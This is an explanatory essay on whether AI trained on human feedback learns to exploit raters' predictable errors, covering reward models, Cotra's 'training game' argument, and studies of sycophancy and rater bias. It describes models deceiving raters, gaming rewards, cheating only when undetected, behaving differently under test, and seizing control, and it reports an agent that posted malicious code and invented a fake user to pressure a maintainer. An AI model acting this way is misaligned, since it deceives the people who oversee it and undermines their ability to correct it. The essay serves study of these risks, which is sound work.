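# Whether AI trained on human feedback learns to exploit its raters' predictable errors

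## From human judgements to a training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of their outputs. A person reads two answers from a chatbot and picks the better one. After many thousands of these choices, developers adjust the chatbot to produce more answers of the kind people pick. Researchers first used the method largely on control problems, according to Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book*, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

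The method rewards whatever the judges approve of, and the judges make mistakes. Judges who read quickly or do not know the subject will accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones, and many of these mistakes follow a pattern. Researchers disagree about how strongly these patterns shape a trained model's behaviour, and about whether a model that knows a lot about people is more likely to exploit such mistakes.

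A rater is a person, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user, whose judgement of an AI's output is used in training. Feedback training means training a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of people's judgements, score highly. Its standard form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### The training pipeline

A language model is first trained to predict text, a stage called pretraining. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". At first the model fills the gap more or less at random. Over millions of sentences, small changes to its internal numbers (its weights) make "right", "around" or "back" more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text, good or bad.

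Developers then fine-tune the model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain that demonstrations alone are not enough because they are expensive, they do not adapt once the dataset is fixed, and qualities such as tone or creativity have no single correct answer to imitate. Most people also find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so the next stage relies on comparisons.

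The survey's running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to various chatbots. Asked who the South African president is, Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The training data includes the prompt, the two answers and which one the rater preferred, but not the reason. The rater may have known the right name, but a rater who knew nothing about South Africa and liked the longer, more careful answer would have produced the same data.

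People work too slowly to score every output that a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. They usually take a pretrained language model, remove its final layer and put in its place one that outputs a single number, r. A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model links these numbers to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

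If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, that a rater prefers A. Equal scores give 50%. To fit the reward model, developers adjust it until it assigns the highest possible probability to the choices that raters actually made. If 70 of 100 raters choose A over B, the score gap that best fits this pair is log(70/30), or about 0.85. Adding ten points to every score would leave the predicted choices unchanged, because they depend only on the gaps between scores.

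In the last stage developers train the policy, which is the chatbot itself seen as a rule for choosing outputs. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm shifts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left unchecked, as Liu and colleagues warn, this process can carry the policy far from its starting point and towards outputs that exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying, named after the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) writes it as a deduction from the reward of each answer y to a prompt x:

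r(x, y) − β · (log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x))

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y, π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the term in brackets over the policy's answers is the KL divergence. Suppose training has raised the probability of some answer from 0.1% to 2%, a factor of 20. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.3 points of reward. If it scores a full point more than the alternatives, giving it still yields a clearly higher reward after the penalty.

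The penalty slows good and bad changes alike because it depends only on distance from the starting model, not on whether answers are right. It can also be weaker than it looks. With β at 0.1, if one answer scores half a point more than another, training to the exact optimum of the trade-off multiplies the ratio of the higher-scoring answer's probability to the other's by about 150 (exp(0.5/0.1) ≈ 148), though real training runs may stop well short of that optimum.

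Some developers skip the separate reward model. The best-known alternative, direct preference optimisation, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, so the raters' choices still define which answer counts as better.

### Correctness, approval and training reward

An output can receive three different scores, and treating them as one causes much confusion. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) defines these scores as correctness, approval and training reward. Correctness is what developers actually want, such as a program that works, and establishing it can take experts with unlimited time. Approval is the judgement of a person, who is usually in a hurry. Training reward is the number used in training, normally a cheap automatic substitute for approval. Approval reflects the weaknesses of the people who give it, and training reward inherits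 those weaknesses and can add its own.

For example, a program meant to return the median of a list of numbers might sort the list and return the middle entry. It correctly returns 2 for the list 3, 1, 2. But for 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3, although the median is 2.5, so its correctness is 0. A rater who has only a few minutes tries two lists of three numbers, sees the right result both times and accepts the program, so approval is 1. If the training process tests the program on the same two lists, the training reward is also 1.

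If a more careful rater tries a list of four, approval drops to 0, but the training reward stays at 1 because the automatic test has not changed. Another program might handle every list correctly in code so tangled that the rater gives up and rejects it. That program has a correctness of 1, an approval of 0 and a training reward of 1.

Wen and colleagues based a training reward on how their raters, students with programming experience, checked code. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they watched the students work and found that they wrote 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The researchers then set the reward to 1 whenever a program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset, whereas a correct program had to pass all of them, 34 on average. The two-test reward tracked the students' verdicts better than correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59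 compared with 0.49. It came close to the correlation between one human and another, which was 0.63.

The practical harm depends on whether people can tell that an output with a high training reward is bad. If they can, they can throw it away. Wen and colleagues regard this as the less harmful case, and most earlier work on exploited rewards had studied it. If a wrong output receives both a high training reward and human approval, the people who were meant to catch the error have missed it.

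### Where the reward comes from in 2026

Paid annotators are the classic source of reward, and laboratories still use them. Anthropic reports in its Claude Opus 5 system card (July 2026) that it uses crowd workers, through data-work platforms, for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

Users supply a second kind of judgement when they click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beneath an answer. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 2025) confirms that the company had used these clicks to train its models. Unlike an annotator comparing answers, a user has a stake in the conversation and has usually seen only one answer.

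An AI judge is a language model that scores outputs in place of a human, often using a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model, and the extensive human annotation it needs, for tasks that are hard to check. Instead, the model being trained scores outputs against rubrics, and DeepSeek trains its judging and its answering together. The company reports that this works better with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". DeepSeek applies reinforcement learning to specialist models and then trains one final model, the one it releases, to match the outputs of more than ten of them. Any habit that a judge rewarded in a specialist can therefore pass to the released model by imitation.

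Other developers besides DeepSeek use rubric-like criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds them in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, though they are often only partly documented. For chat and role-play, GLM-5's developers score qualities such as expressiveness, creativity and coherence over long dialogues. These qualities are matters of taste, and someone had to decide to include them in the score.

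The remaining source is the automatic check, such as a comparison with a known mathematical answer or a set of unit tests, which are small programs that run the model's code and inspect the result. Josh McGrath, who works on post-training at OpenAI, compared this source with human feedback in Latent Space's *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1*, an interview from the end of 2025. Both kinds of training use the same family of algorithms but different data, and a verified answer is a more trustworthy signal than a preference nobody can verify. How much more trustworthy depends on how thorough the check is. The two-test reward for programs was fully automatic, but it still tested only easy cases, as the raters tended to do.

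Published documents only partly show how much human judgement is left in the mixture. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists "human-preference data" among the material used after pretraining, and user chats as another source of training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning". Anthropic may also train on conversations when users send feedback or opt in, but it does not specify whether it uses the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings themselves as reward.

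OpenAI's documents are less direct. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) mentions interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, data created by experienced professionals, and synthetic data from earlier models, but leaves out how the company computes rewards. In May 2025 OpenAI described its reinforcement learning as using reward signals "from a variety of sources". In an undated privacy document, it says it uses feedback from AI trainers, red teamers (people who probe a model for failures), employees and consenting users.

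In mid-2026, leading models were still being trained on people's preferences. Anthropic and Google say they did this, and OpenAI very probably did too. None of the three publishes the share of reward that comes from people. That share has probably shrunk, given that much of the work now has checkable answers and DeepSeek reports needing little annotation. Human judgement also enters when no rater is involved, through the rubrics people write and the human text from which an AI judge learned what a good answer looks like.

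### Four links from error to behaviour

A rater's mistake becomes a pattern in a model's behavior only if several things go wrong in sequence, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

A model can learn to exploit raters' errors only if those errors are predictable. Suppose 100 raters compare a right answer with a wrong one, and each errs at random 30% of the time. The right answer wins about 70 comparisons, and the fitted gap is 0.85 in its favour. The random errors narrow the gap but don't reverse it, and more data makes the estimate more precise. If instead 70 of the 100 raters prefer the wrong answer because they share a misconception, the gap is 0.85 in favour of the wrong answer, and more data makes that estimate more precise too. A blind spot is a shared, repeatable error of this sort, in which raters regularly accept a kind of bad output or reject a kind of good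 output.

The raters' error must then carry over into the reward. A reward model sees a limited number of comparisons and has to generalise from them. It may fail to pick up a rater's blind spot, or it may pick one up in one subject and apply it everywhere. Wen and colleagues give the example of raters who are susceptible to rhetoric, whose verdicts may train a reward model to score rhetoric highly. If the reward comes from a thorough automatic check, the raters' error may not affect it at all.

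The algorithm can reinforce only what the policy produces, so the policy must produce some output that benefits from the blind spot before training can make that output more likely. Wen and colleagues point out a further hurdle. The policy is trained on the training reward and never directly on human approval, so a trick that works on the reward model fools people only if they share its weakness.

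Finally, a policy's knowledge of people might help it exploit its raters. It could learn to do so through trial and selection alone, without understanding who they are, but pretraining has already exposed it to an enormous number of arguments, sales pitches, excuses and reviews, along with people's reactions to them. The policy might use that knowledge to reason about its raters and choose what will please them, or it might simply start with more ways of being convincingly wrong, any of which training could then reinforce.

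## The training-game argument

A policy that understands its raters can use that knowledge to serve them well or to get better marks from them, and these aims require different behaviour when the raters are wrong. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued that training would push a capable enough policy towards pursuing better marks. She imagined a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. Alex first learns to predict text and video and to imitate people working at computers. Magma then trains it by reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks. Some rewards come from automatic scores, such as the result of a game, but people decide what counts as doing well.

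The argument has four steps:

1. A capable model understands its raters' psychology.
2. Raters reward some falsehoods and penalise some truths.
3. A policy that tracks what raters will approve of therefore scores higher than one that is simply honest.
4. Training favours the policy that scores higher.

Cotra calls the resulting behaviour "playing the training game". The model makes its behaviour look as desirable as possible to the people who give reward, and knowingly disregards their intent whenever it conflicts with getting reward. A chatbot that has learned to flatter without understanding why flattery earns reward does not meet this definition, although its raters may suffer the same harm.

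### What the model knows and what raters get wrong

The first premise concerns what Cotra calls situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is, what shaped it and who has power over it. Characters in a video game have none, and a dog has a little if it knows that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking. A college student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marking of essays has more, as does a young lawyer who knows that drinking with colleagues after work affects who becomes a partner. Cotra expects Alex to understand its position in more detail than the student or the lawyer.

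It would be hard to keep Alex from learning about its raters and how it is trained. Every rating gives some evidence of what raters look for, what they fail to understand and which biases they have. Magma also wants Alex to automate AI research, which requires knowing how people train models.

To support the second premise, Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably earn more reward by hiding or softening the discovery than by reporting it. Cotra would find it very surprising if a modern company's staff weren't also certain of some things that are false. Raters can also make predictable errors without holding a false doctrine, as the students in Wen and colleagues' study did by testing only lightly.

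Such errors reward more than outright lies. Alex could appear more hardworking or ethical than it is. It could also cause harms that people tend to underrate, such as small ones spread over many people or rare disasters. In Cotra's example, Alex makes a supply chain more efficient from day to day but more fragile in a severe shortage. People notice the efficiency, but they don't notice the fragility until such a shortage occurs.

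### An honest policy and a rater-tracking one

The third premise follows from arithmetic. Suppose Magma trains on 100 tasks, each worth one point. The raters approve the right answer on 90 tasks, but on the other 10 they share misconceptions that lead them to reject the right answer and approve a particular wrong one. An honest policy that knows all the right answers scores 90, while a rater-tracking policy that also knows the misconceptions scores 100 by giving the raters the answers they expect.

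If Magma finds better raters, who err on only one task, the honest policy scores 99 and its rival still scores 100. If the raters never err, both score 100, so the honest policy can tie with its rival but never beat it. Cotra argues more generally that honesty can tie only if the training data contains no situation in which Alex could realise that dishonesty or manipulation would raise its reward. A tie would still not ensure honesty, because the reward would not favour either policy.

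The fourth premise needs its own support because training may never find a policy that would score higher. Cotra's claim that training gives Alex an incentive to play the game means only that playing it would earn more reward than other behaviour. Cotra also believes that training would find this policy, and rejects the usual arguments that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, inherently favours honesty.

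### Why the obvious remedies change the game

Better raters are the most natural remedy, but Alex could still exploit the errors of the best ones available. Cotra's *Appendices* to the essay describe a scheme in which Alex answers questions from people who believe the Earth is flat, while people who know it is round score the answers for honesty. Magma could build a series of such steps, with sixth graders judging what Alex tells third graders, ninth graders judging what it tells sixth graders, and so on. Alex might learn that someone better informed is always watching. But it could also work out who the best available raters are and behave as if they were judging every answer, including on questions they get wrong. When the Church taught that the Sun orbits the Earth, for example, even its best scholars would not have rewarded Alex for saying the opposite.

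Magma could also require Alex to justify its answers. Cotra expects this to work well in mathematics and physics, where a proof or demonstration can easily settle a question. In economics or public policy, raters have to weigh softer arguments, and the most persuasive argument is not always the most correct. Raters can also be wrong about what counts as good evidence. A medieval rater, for example, would have marked down an astronomical argument that contradicted scripture, even if good observations supported it.

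More varied raters might cancel out one another's errors. If some lean left and others lean right, and Alex cannot tell which kind it has, slanting an answer either way risks a lower rating. Cotra grants that this uncertainty could make Alex less manipulative. But nearly all raters share some errors, such as a weakness for flattery, and Alex may find clues to who is judging. A very mixed set of tasks could even make the problem worse, because fixed habits work badly in unfamiliar situations, which gives an advantage to a model that works out each time how to get the most reward.

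The last remedy is to punish cheating when someone catches it, or to stage temptations and punish Alex for giving in. Cotra replies that Alex could learn to cheat only when nobody is likely to find out later. For instance, it might discover a security flaw that depends on knowledge no Magma engineer has. It could then be fairly sure the opportunity was not a trap, because nobody at Magma could have set it.

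A small calculation shows how much punishment can do. Let p be the probability that the raters are wrong about a task. The honest answer earns 1 − p points on average. The falsehood they would approve of earns a point when they are wrong, and costs c points when they are right and catch it, so its average is p − c(1 − p). Lying pays when

p > (1 + c) / (2 + c)

With no penalty, lying scores better on average than honesty once p exceeds 50%. With a penalty of 8 points, p must exceed 90%, and with a penalty of 98 points, 99%. Heavier penalties therefore remove the incentive to lie in most cases, but not in those where the model assigns the highest probability to its raters being wrong. These cases will become more common as a model's knowledge outgrows its raters'.

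Punishment might achieve more than this if models learn to manipulate gradually. A model that lies clumsily at first gets caught, loses reward and may never become good enough at lying to gain reward from it. A defender could answer that Alex would become persuasive through honest work, such as explaining science to beginners, and would start to deceive only once it was good enough to succeed. But a model that holds back because it might get caught is already planning for reward, and the argument was supposed to show how training produces such a model.

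Cotra expects the remedies to eliminate most everyday problems, such as prejudiced speech or carelessly deleted code, and leave a model that looks fit for sale.

### How much a small gap matters

In the arithmetic above, honesty earns less reward than playing the game whether the raters err on ten tasks or on one, but the first case is more worrying. Cotra concedes that if honesty received "almost as much reward" as playing the game, training might still favor honesty because saying what one believes is simpler, though this is far from certain. Cotra expects the gap in reward to be large because human blind spots are large. The argument therefore depends on how often raters err in ways a model can predict, which logic alone cannot establish.

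The example also assumes that the rater-tracking policy never makes a mistake about its raters. A less accurate policy might recognise 8 of the 10 misconceptions and suspect one that isn't there on 3 of the other 90 tasks. It would score 87 + 8 = 95, still well above the honest policy's 90. With the better raters, who err once, it might recognise that error but again raise 3 false alarms. It would then score 96 + 1 = 97, below the honest policy's 99. A more cautious policy would avoid most of these losses by departing from the truth only when it was confident. But it has to learn when to be confident, and good raters make few errors for it to learn from. In 10,000 tasks it would meet 1,000 errors from the first group of raters and 100 from the second.

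The KL penalty for straying from the starting model does not favor honesty any more when rater errors are rare than when they are common. The penalty applies only to tasks on which the honest policy and the error-exploiting policy answer differently, so as those tasks become rarer, it shrinks in proportion to the reward gained by exploiting the errors.

Another policy can match the perfect score of 100. It answers honestly on 99 tasks and has learned, by trial and error, to give the approved wrong answer on the remaining one. It has no understanding of its raters and no general willingness to deceive them. Reward alone cannot distinguish this policy from one that always looks for chances to exploit rater errors. Learning the errors one by one is easy when they are few and always of the same kind, but when they are numerous and take new forms, a general understanding of raters becomes the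 more efficient way to score well. Cotra assumes a model trained on very diverse and difficult tasks, where numerous and varied errors are more likely.

### From manipulation to takeover

The essay's more modest conclusion is that training on human feedback will lead AI systems to manipulate their raters to some extent. Cotra does not think this would be a catastrophe by itself, since students, consultants, advertisers and politicians also bend the truth for the people who judge them, and society survives it. Much more support is needed for the essay's larger conclusion that AI systems trained this way would probably end up seizing control from humanity.

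Cotra states three of the extra premises explicitly. The first is that companies race to build the most powerful models they can. The second is that human feedback on diverse tasks, scaled up, is enough to produce models that could defeat humanity if they tried. The third is that companies take only basic precautions, testing whether a model behaves well without guarding specifically against takeover. Cotra adopts the first and third to make the discussion clearer, not as predictions.

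The story contains other premises. After Magma releases Alex, perhaps in millions of copies, research moves so fast that people can no longer follow it. They reward Alex for crude results, such as rising profits, because they cannot judge the decisions that led to those results. Alex's disposition from training must also carry over to this new setting. If Alex wants reward, it can now get more by controlling the computers that record reward than by pleasing the people who grant it. If Alex wants something else, Cotra argues, freedom from human control would probably still help. Failed attempts to take control would not necessarily serve as a warning, since punishing them could teach Alex to wait for a better chance.

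An AI that wants reward may not try to seize power. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers could give some AI systems what they want when doing so takes few resources, even if what they want is positive reinforcement of their behaviour. A model content with a high score has less to gain from a coup. The essay accepts that this would not remain safe once such systems were vastly more powerful than humanity.

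The modest conclusion could hold even if any of these premises failed. A policy that has memorised ten popular falsehoods has manipulated its raters in effect, but it has no plan to carry into the outside world. Cotra connects the two conclusions by arguing that a model which plays the training game has learned some strategy other than honesty and obedience, and that this strategy could generalise in catastrophic ways. That possibility is a much weaker claim than the arithmetic showing that honesty loses points.

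Cotra was "not confident" even in the conditional version of the claim, and doubted that experiments on the models of 2022 could settle it, because those models lacked the creativity and situational awareness to play the training game. In a March 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was below its earlier peak, because the public had reacted more cautiously than expected and there were more promising options for research. Both reasons bear on the premises about racing and weak precautions.

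### The argument in November 2026

Cotra named Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and helped invent RLHF, as the strongest influence on these views. Christiano gave the 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9–11 November, hosted by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Christiano told the audience that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Shivaune Field reported for Forbes Australia in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). The underlying worry is close to Cotra's, that training rewards a model for a high score rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Hinton made the same distinction between a system that gives answers people like and one that pursues the goals they intended.

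Christiano also described models as having an ability that Cotra had found lacking four years earlier. Systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). If so, the first premise no longer depends on a hypothetical model.

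The lectures' most vivid example supports the argument less directly. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a software project. When the human maintainer stood in the way, Field writes, the agent invented a user of the product to argue that the request was reasonable. This is strong evidence that a model will deceive a person to complete a task. But the maintainer was not a rater, and the incident does not show that the model learned to deceive from its raters' errors.

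Christiano's estimates depend heavily on the pace of development. In the first lecture, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano called takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published the following week (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within that year at about one in three if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that the short-term danger comes mainly from AI systems automating AI research, together with laboratories too insecure to stop the results from leaking. Raters' errors help explain why a model might have the wrong aims, but one cannot derive these estimates from them. Christiano now thinks the industry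 is heading into the race that Cotra assumed for the sake of argument.

Christiano is somewhat hopeful that better graders would do more than change the game a model plays. In Patel's summary of his view, better graders and fixes for exploited rewards should help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

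Other specialists disagree about how hard the problem is. At a conference in August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, said that current human institutions cannot align superhuman AI. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the organisation Resolution, signalled strong disagreement (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025) called most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

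Good behaviour in today's models does not show which of these views is right. Cotra pointed out in 2022 that if developers train out one fault after another until their tests detect none, the model may have become trustworthy, or it may have learned what the tests check for.

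## The errors human raters make predictably

Cotra's argument depends on raters erring in ways a model can predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that they do. In item 20 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, he writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". An error is compactly describable if a short rule covers many cases of it, such as "raters believe confident answers about medicine". A model that learns this rule can apply it to questions no rater has seen. If the errors were unrelated, there would be no such rule to learn, and knowing some of them would not help a model predict others.

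Item 20 concludes that a model that faithfully learns human feedback also learns the errors in it, because predicting raters' answers accurately includes predicting their mistakes. It also makes the much stronger claim that an AI that perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the raters.

### Random errors and patterned ones

Zack M. Davis's *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* is a dialogue between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Simplicia objects that neural networks learn well even when bad labels far outnumber good ones, and asks why biased ratings shouldn't then cause "a small performance reduction, rather than ... death".

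In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, adding up to 100 randomly labelled images for each correctly labelled one. Their best network still recognised over 90% of the digits in a clean test set.

A network can learn to recognize digits from mostly wrong labels if the errors are spread evenly. Suppose images of a 1 get one correct label for every 100 chosen at random from the ten digits. Of those 101 labels, on average, 11 are "1" and each of the other nine digits appears 10 times. Ninety labels are wrong, but the right one is still the most common, and with enough images a network can detect that lead. If two of the wrong labels change from "4" and "9" to "7", there are still 90 wrong labels, but "7" leads by 12 to 11, and a network that learns the most common label will call the digit a 7.

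*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain networks trained on unlimited data with evenly spread labeling errors become as accurate as any classifier can be, provided that the share of wrong labels stays below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of possible labels. This limit is 90% for ten digits and 50% for a rater choosing between two answers, but the proof does not cover patterned errors.

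Rolnick and colleagues tested patterned errors by making one wrong digit more common than the others. The networks coped as long as the correct label stayed the most likely, even by a small margin. Performance suffered when the most common wrong label became as likely as the correct one, and the researchers did not test cases where it was more likely. Their experiment therefore supports Simplicia where a minority of raters share a mistake, but does not cover the case that worries Yudkowsky, where most of them do. Random errors also increased the number of clean labels a network needed to reach 90% accuracy, from 2,000 with ten random labels per clean one to 10,000 with fifty.

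Real preference data probably contains many random errors. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) found that a reward model contradicted the human choice in 26% of its training pairs, and that a second language model usually disagreed with the human choice on those pairs too. Systematic errors are harder to notice because the people who check a model may share them. *Working with Label Errors in NLP*, which covers datasets for language tasks, warns that a model can learn false cues from systematic errors and then score well on test data that contains the same errors.

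### Whether a slight bias does harm

In a written dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Eli Tyre asked the alignment researcher John Wentworth a version of Simplicia's question. Tyre accepted that a reward model trained on biased ratings would be wrong in some places and that something would be lost there, but he asked why it would be catastrophic for the model to be a little off in a predictable direction.

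Wentworth replied that small errors would be fine if the ratings were approximately right everywhere. Wentworth thinks the word "bias" is misleading because it suggests the data is nearly correct, when ratings are wildly wrong about some things. For example, someone who spends 95% of a day at a theme park in queues may remember queues as only 30% of it. Tyre gave an example that doesn't depend on such large errors. At twenty, Tyre tried to maximise the number of pages read per day and ended up reading lighter books.

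A small bias does little damage when most raters can recognise the right answer. Suppose raters who see two equally good answers pick the more confident one 56% of the time. Under the reward formula, the model then learns to add log(56/44), or about 0.24, to the reward for confidence. Suppose also that on some question 70% of raters would recognise the right answer if both were equally confident, a reward gap of 0.85. If the right answer is cautious and the wrong one confident, the gap shrinks to 0.61, and about 65% of raters still choose correctly.

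On a harder question, raters cannot tell which answer is right, so correctness adds nothing to the reward, and the confident wrong answer scores 0.24 higher than the cautious right one. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, training to the exact optimum would multiply the odds of the confident answer over the cautious one by about 11 (exp(0.24/0.1)). The digit experiments do not show this effect. A classifier can ignore a minority's mistake because it only has to predict the most common label, but a reward model adds up everything that sways raters, so even a slight preference decides the outcome when they have no stronger reason to choose.

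Tyre and Wentworth agreed that the problem would largely disappear if raters were omniscient. They differed more on what an AI trained by ordinary raters would come to want. Wentworth, like Cotra, expected training to favour the higher-scoring aim, so that the AI would pursue its own idea of the rating process. Tyre thought the AI might learn simpler lessons, such as not hurting people, before it understood how people rated it. Wentworth also pointed out that item 20 describes what would happen if an AI optimised hard for ratings, not whether training would produce such an AI.

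### Haste

Readers can tell at once whether a writer sounds sure, but they need minutes to check a fact. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. The researchers gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", or assertively, as if they were very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers then looked for errors in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and the researchers checked a subset themselves, standing in for experts.

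| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Crowdworkers flagged roughly one assertive answer as faulty for every eleven the researchers flagged, compared with more than one for every two among the cautious answers. The exact rates are uncertain because the researchers checked only about 300 answers, some 60 for each of five styles of instruction. The researchers also knew what they were testing, which could have biased their judgments. But a few misjudged answers would not easily explain why the two groups' figures moved in opposite directions.

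In a related experiment, the same researchers slipped in answers to the wrong question, and crowdworkers rated these lower 97% of the time, so inattention does not explain their mistakes. They also marked these answers down for factual errors, although an answer to the wrong question can be accurate. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression first and let it influence their judgement of each detail.

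Haste is the more likely cause of the raters' mistakes. The instructions told crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they were paid £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so the typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. More time should help, and Hosking and colleagues recommend trained raters with an incentive to be careful. For most preference data, raters aren't asked about errors at all, only for an overall verdict. When other crowdworkers gave each answer a score from 1 to 5, a refusal to answer lowered the score far more than a factual error did.

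### Missing knowledge

Extra time helps a rater little if they cannot find out the truth. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied this using 266 common misconceptions. A user stated each misconception, and crowdworkers chose between an answer that corrected it with an explanation and one that agreed with it persuasively. The researchers made each false answer as tempting as they could by generating 4,096 and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. Five people judged each pair without internet access.

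The crowdworkers usually preferred the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. They made mistakes because they did not know enough to tell when a persuasive argument was wrong. Flattery cannot explain these mistakes, because the beliefs in question were the users' and not the crowdworkers' own.

Sharma and colleagues suggest combining the judgements of more people, which helps only if most of them are right. If each of five raters independently has a 70% chance of choosing correctly, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If a persuasive falsehood lowers each rater's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 32% of the time, which is worse than relying on one rater. Expertise or access to sources would raise each rater's chance, at least on questions where experts know the answer.

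Asking raters to score accuracy separately doesn't give them the knowledge they need to spot errors. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare answers that contained deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. The researchers then asked for separate scores on different qualities, so that good style could not make up for false content. Language models became much better at judging factual accuracy, but crowdworkers did not improve significantly. If the crowdworkers had noticed the errors but cared more about style, their separate accuracy scores should have reflected the errors. They probably missed many of them, through haste or ignorance.

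### Taste

Raters also reward qualities they like for their own sake, including agreement. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from the data Anthropic collected to train helpful assistants, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the human choice from these features. It was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

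No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, the size of the bias in the calculation above. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences consistently had one of the strongest effects. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances, so this data rewards both truthfulness and agreement, which conflict only when the user is wrong.

Agreeing with someone who is right is not an error. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. It used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer went along with it, in three collections of human choices. In Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 28.4%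 of pairs and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points, and the rest were ties.

| Gap in favour of the more agreeable answer (percentage points) | Chatbot Arena | Anthropic's data | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore deserved. The clearest exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters strongly favoured answers that supported users whose moral or personal claims were invalid. These voters were judging answers to their own questions, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers only imagined having written the requests, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries for a study of differing values. A personal stake would explain the difference, but the comparison does not prove it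 because the collections also contain different questions. When more was at stake for the user, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in Anthropic's data. More time or expertise would not obviously correct raters' wish to hear that they are right, but changing who rates or what they are asked to judge might.

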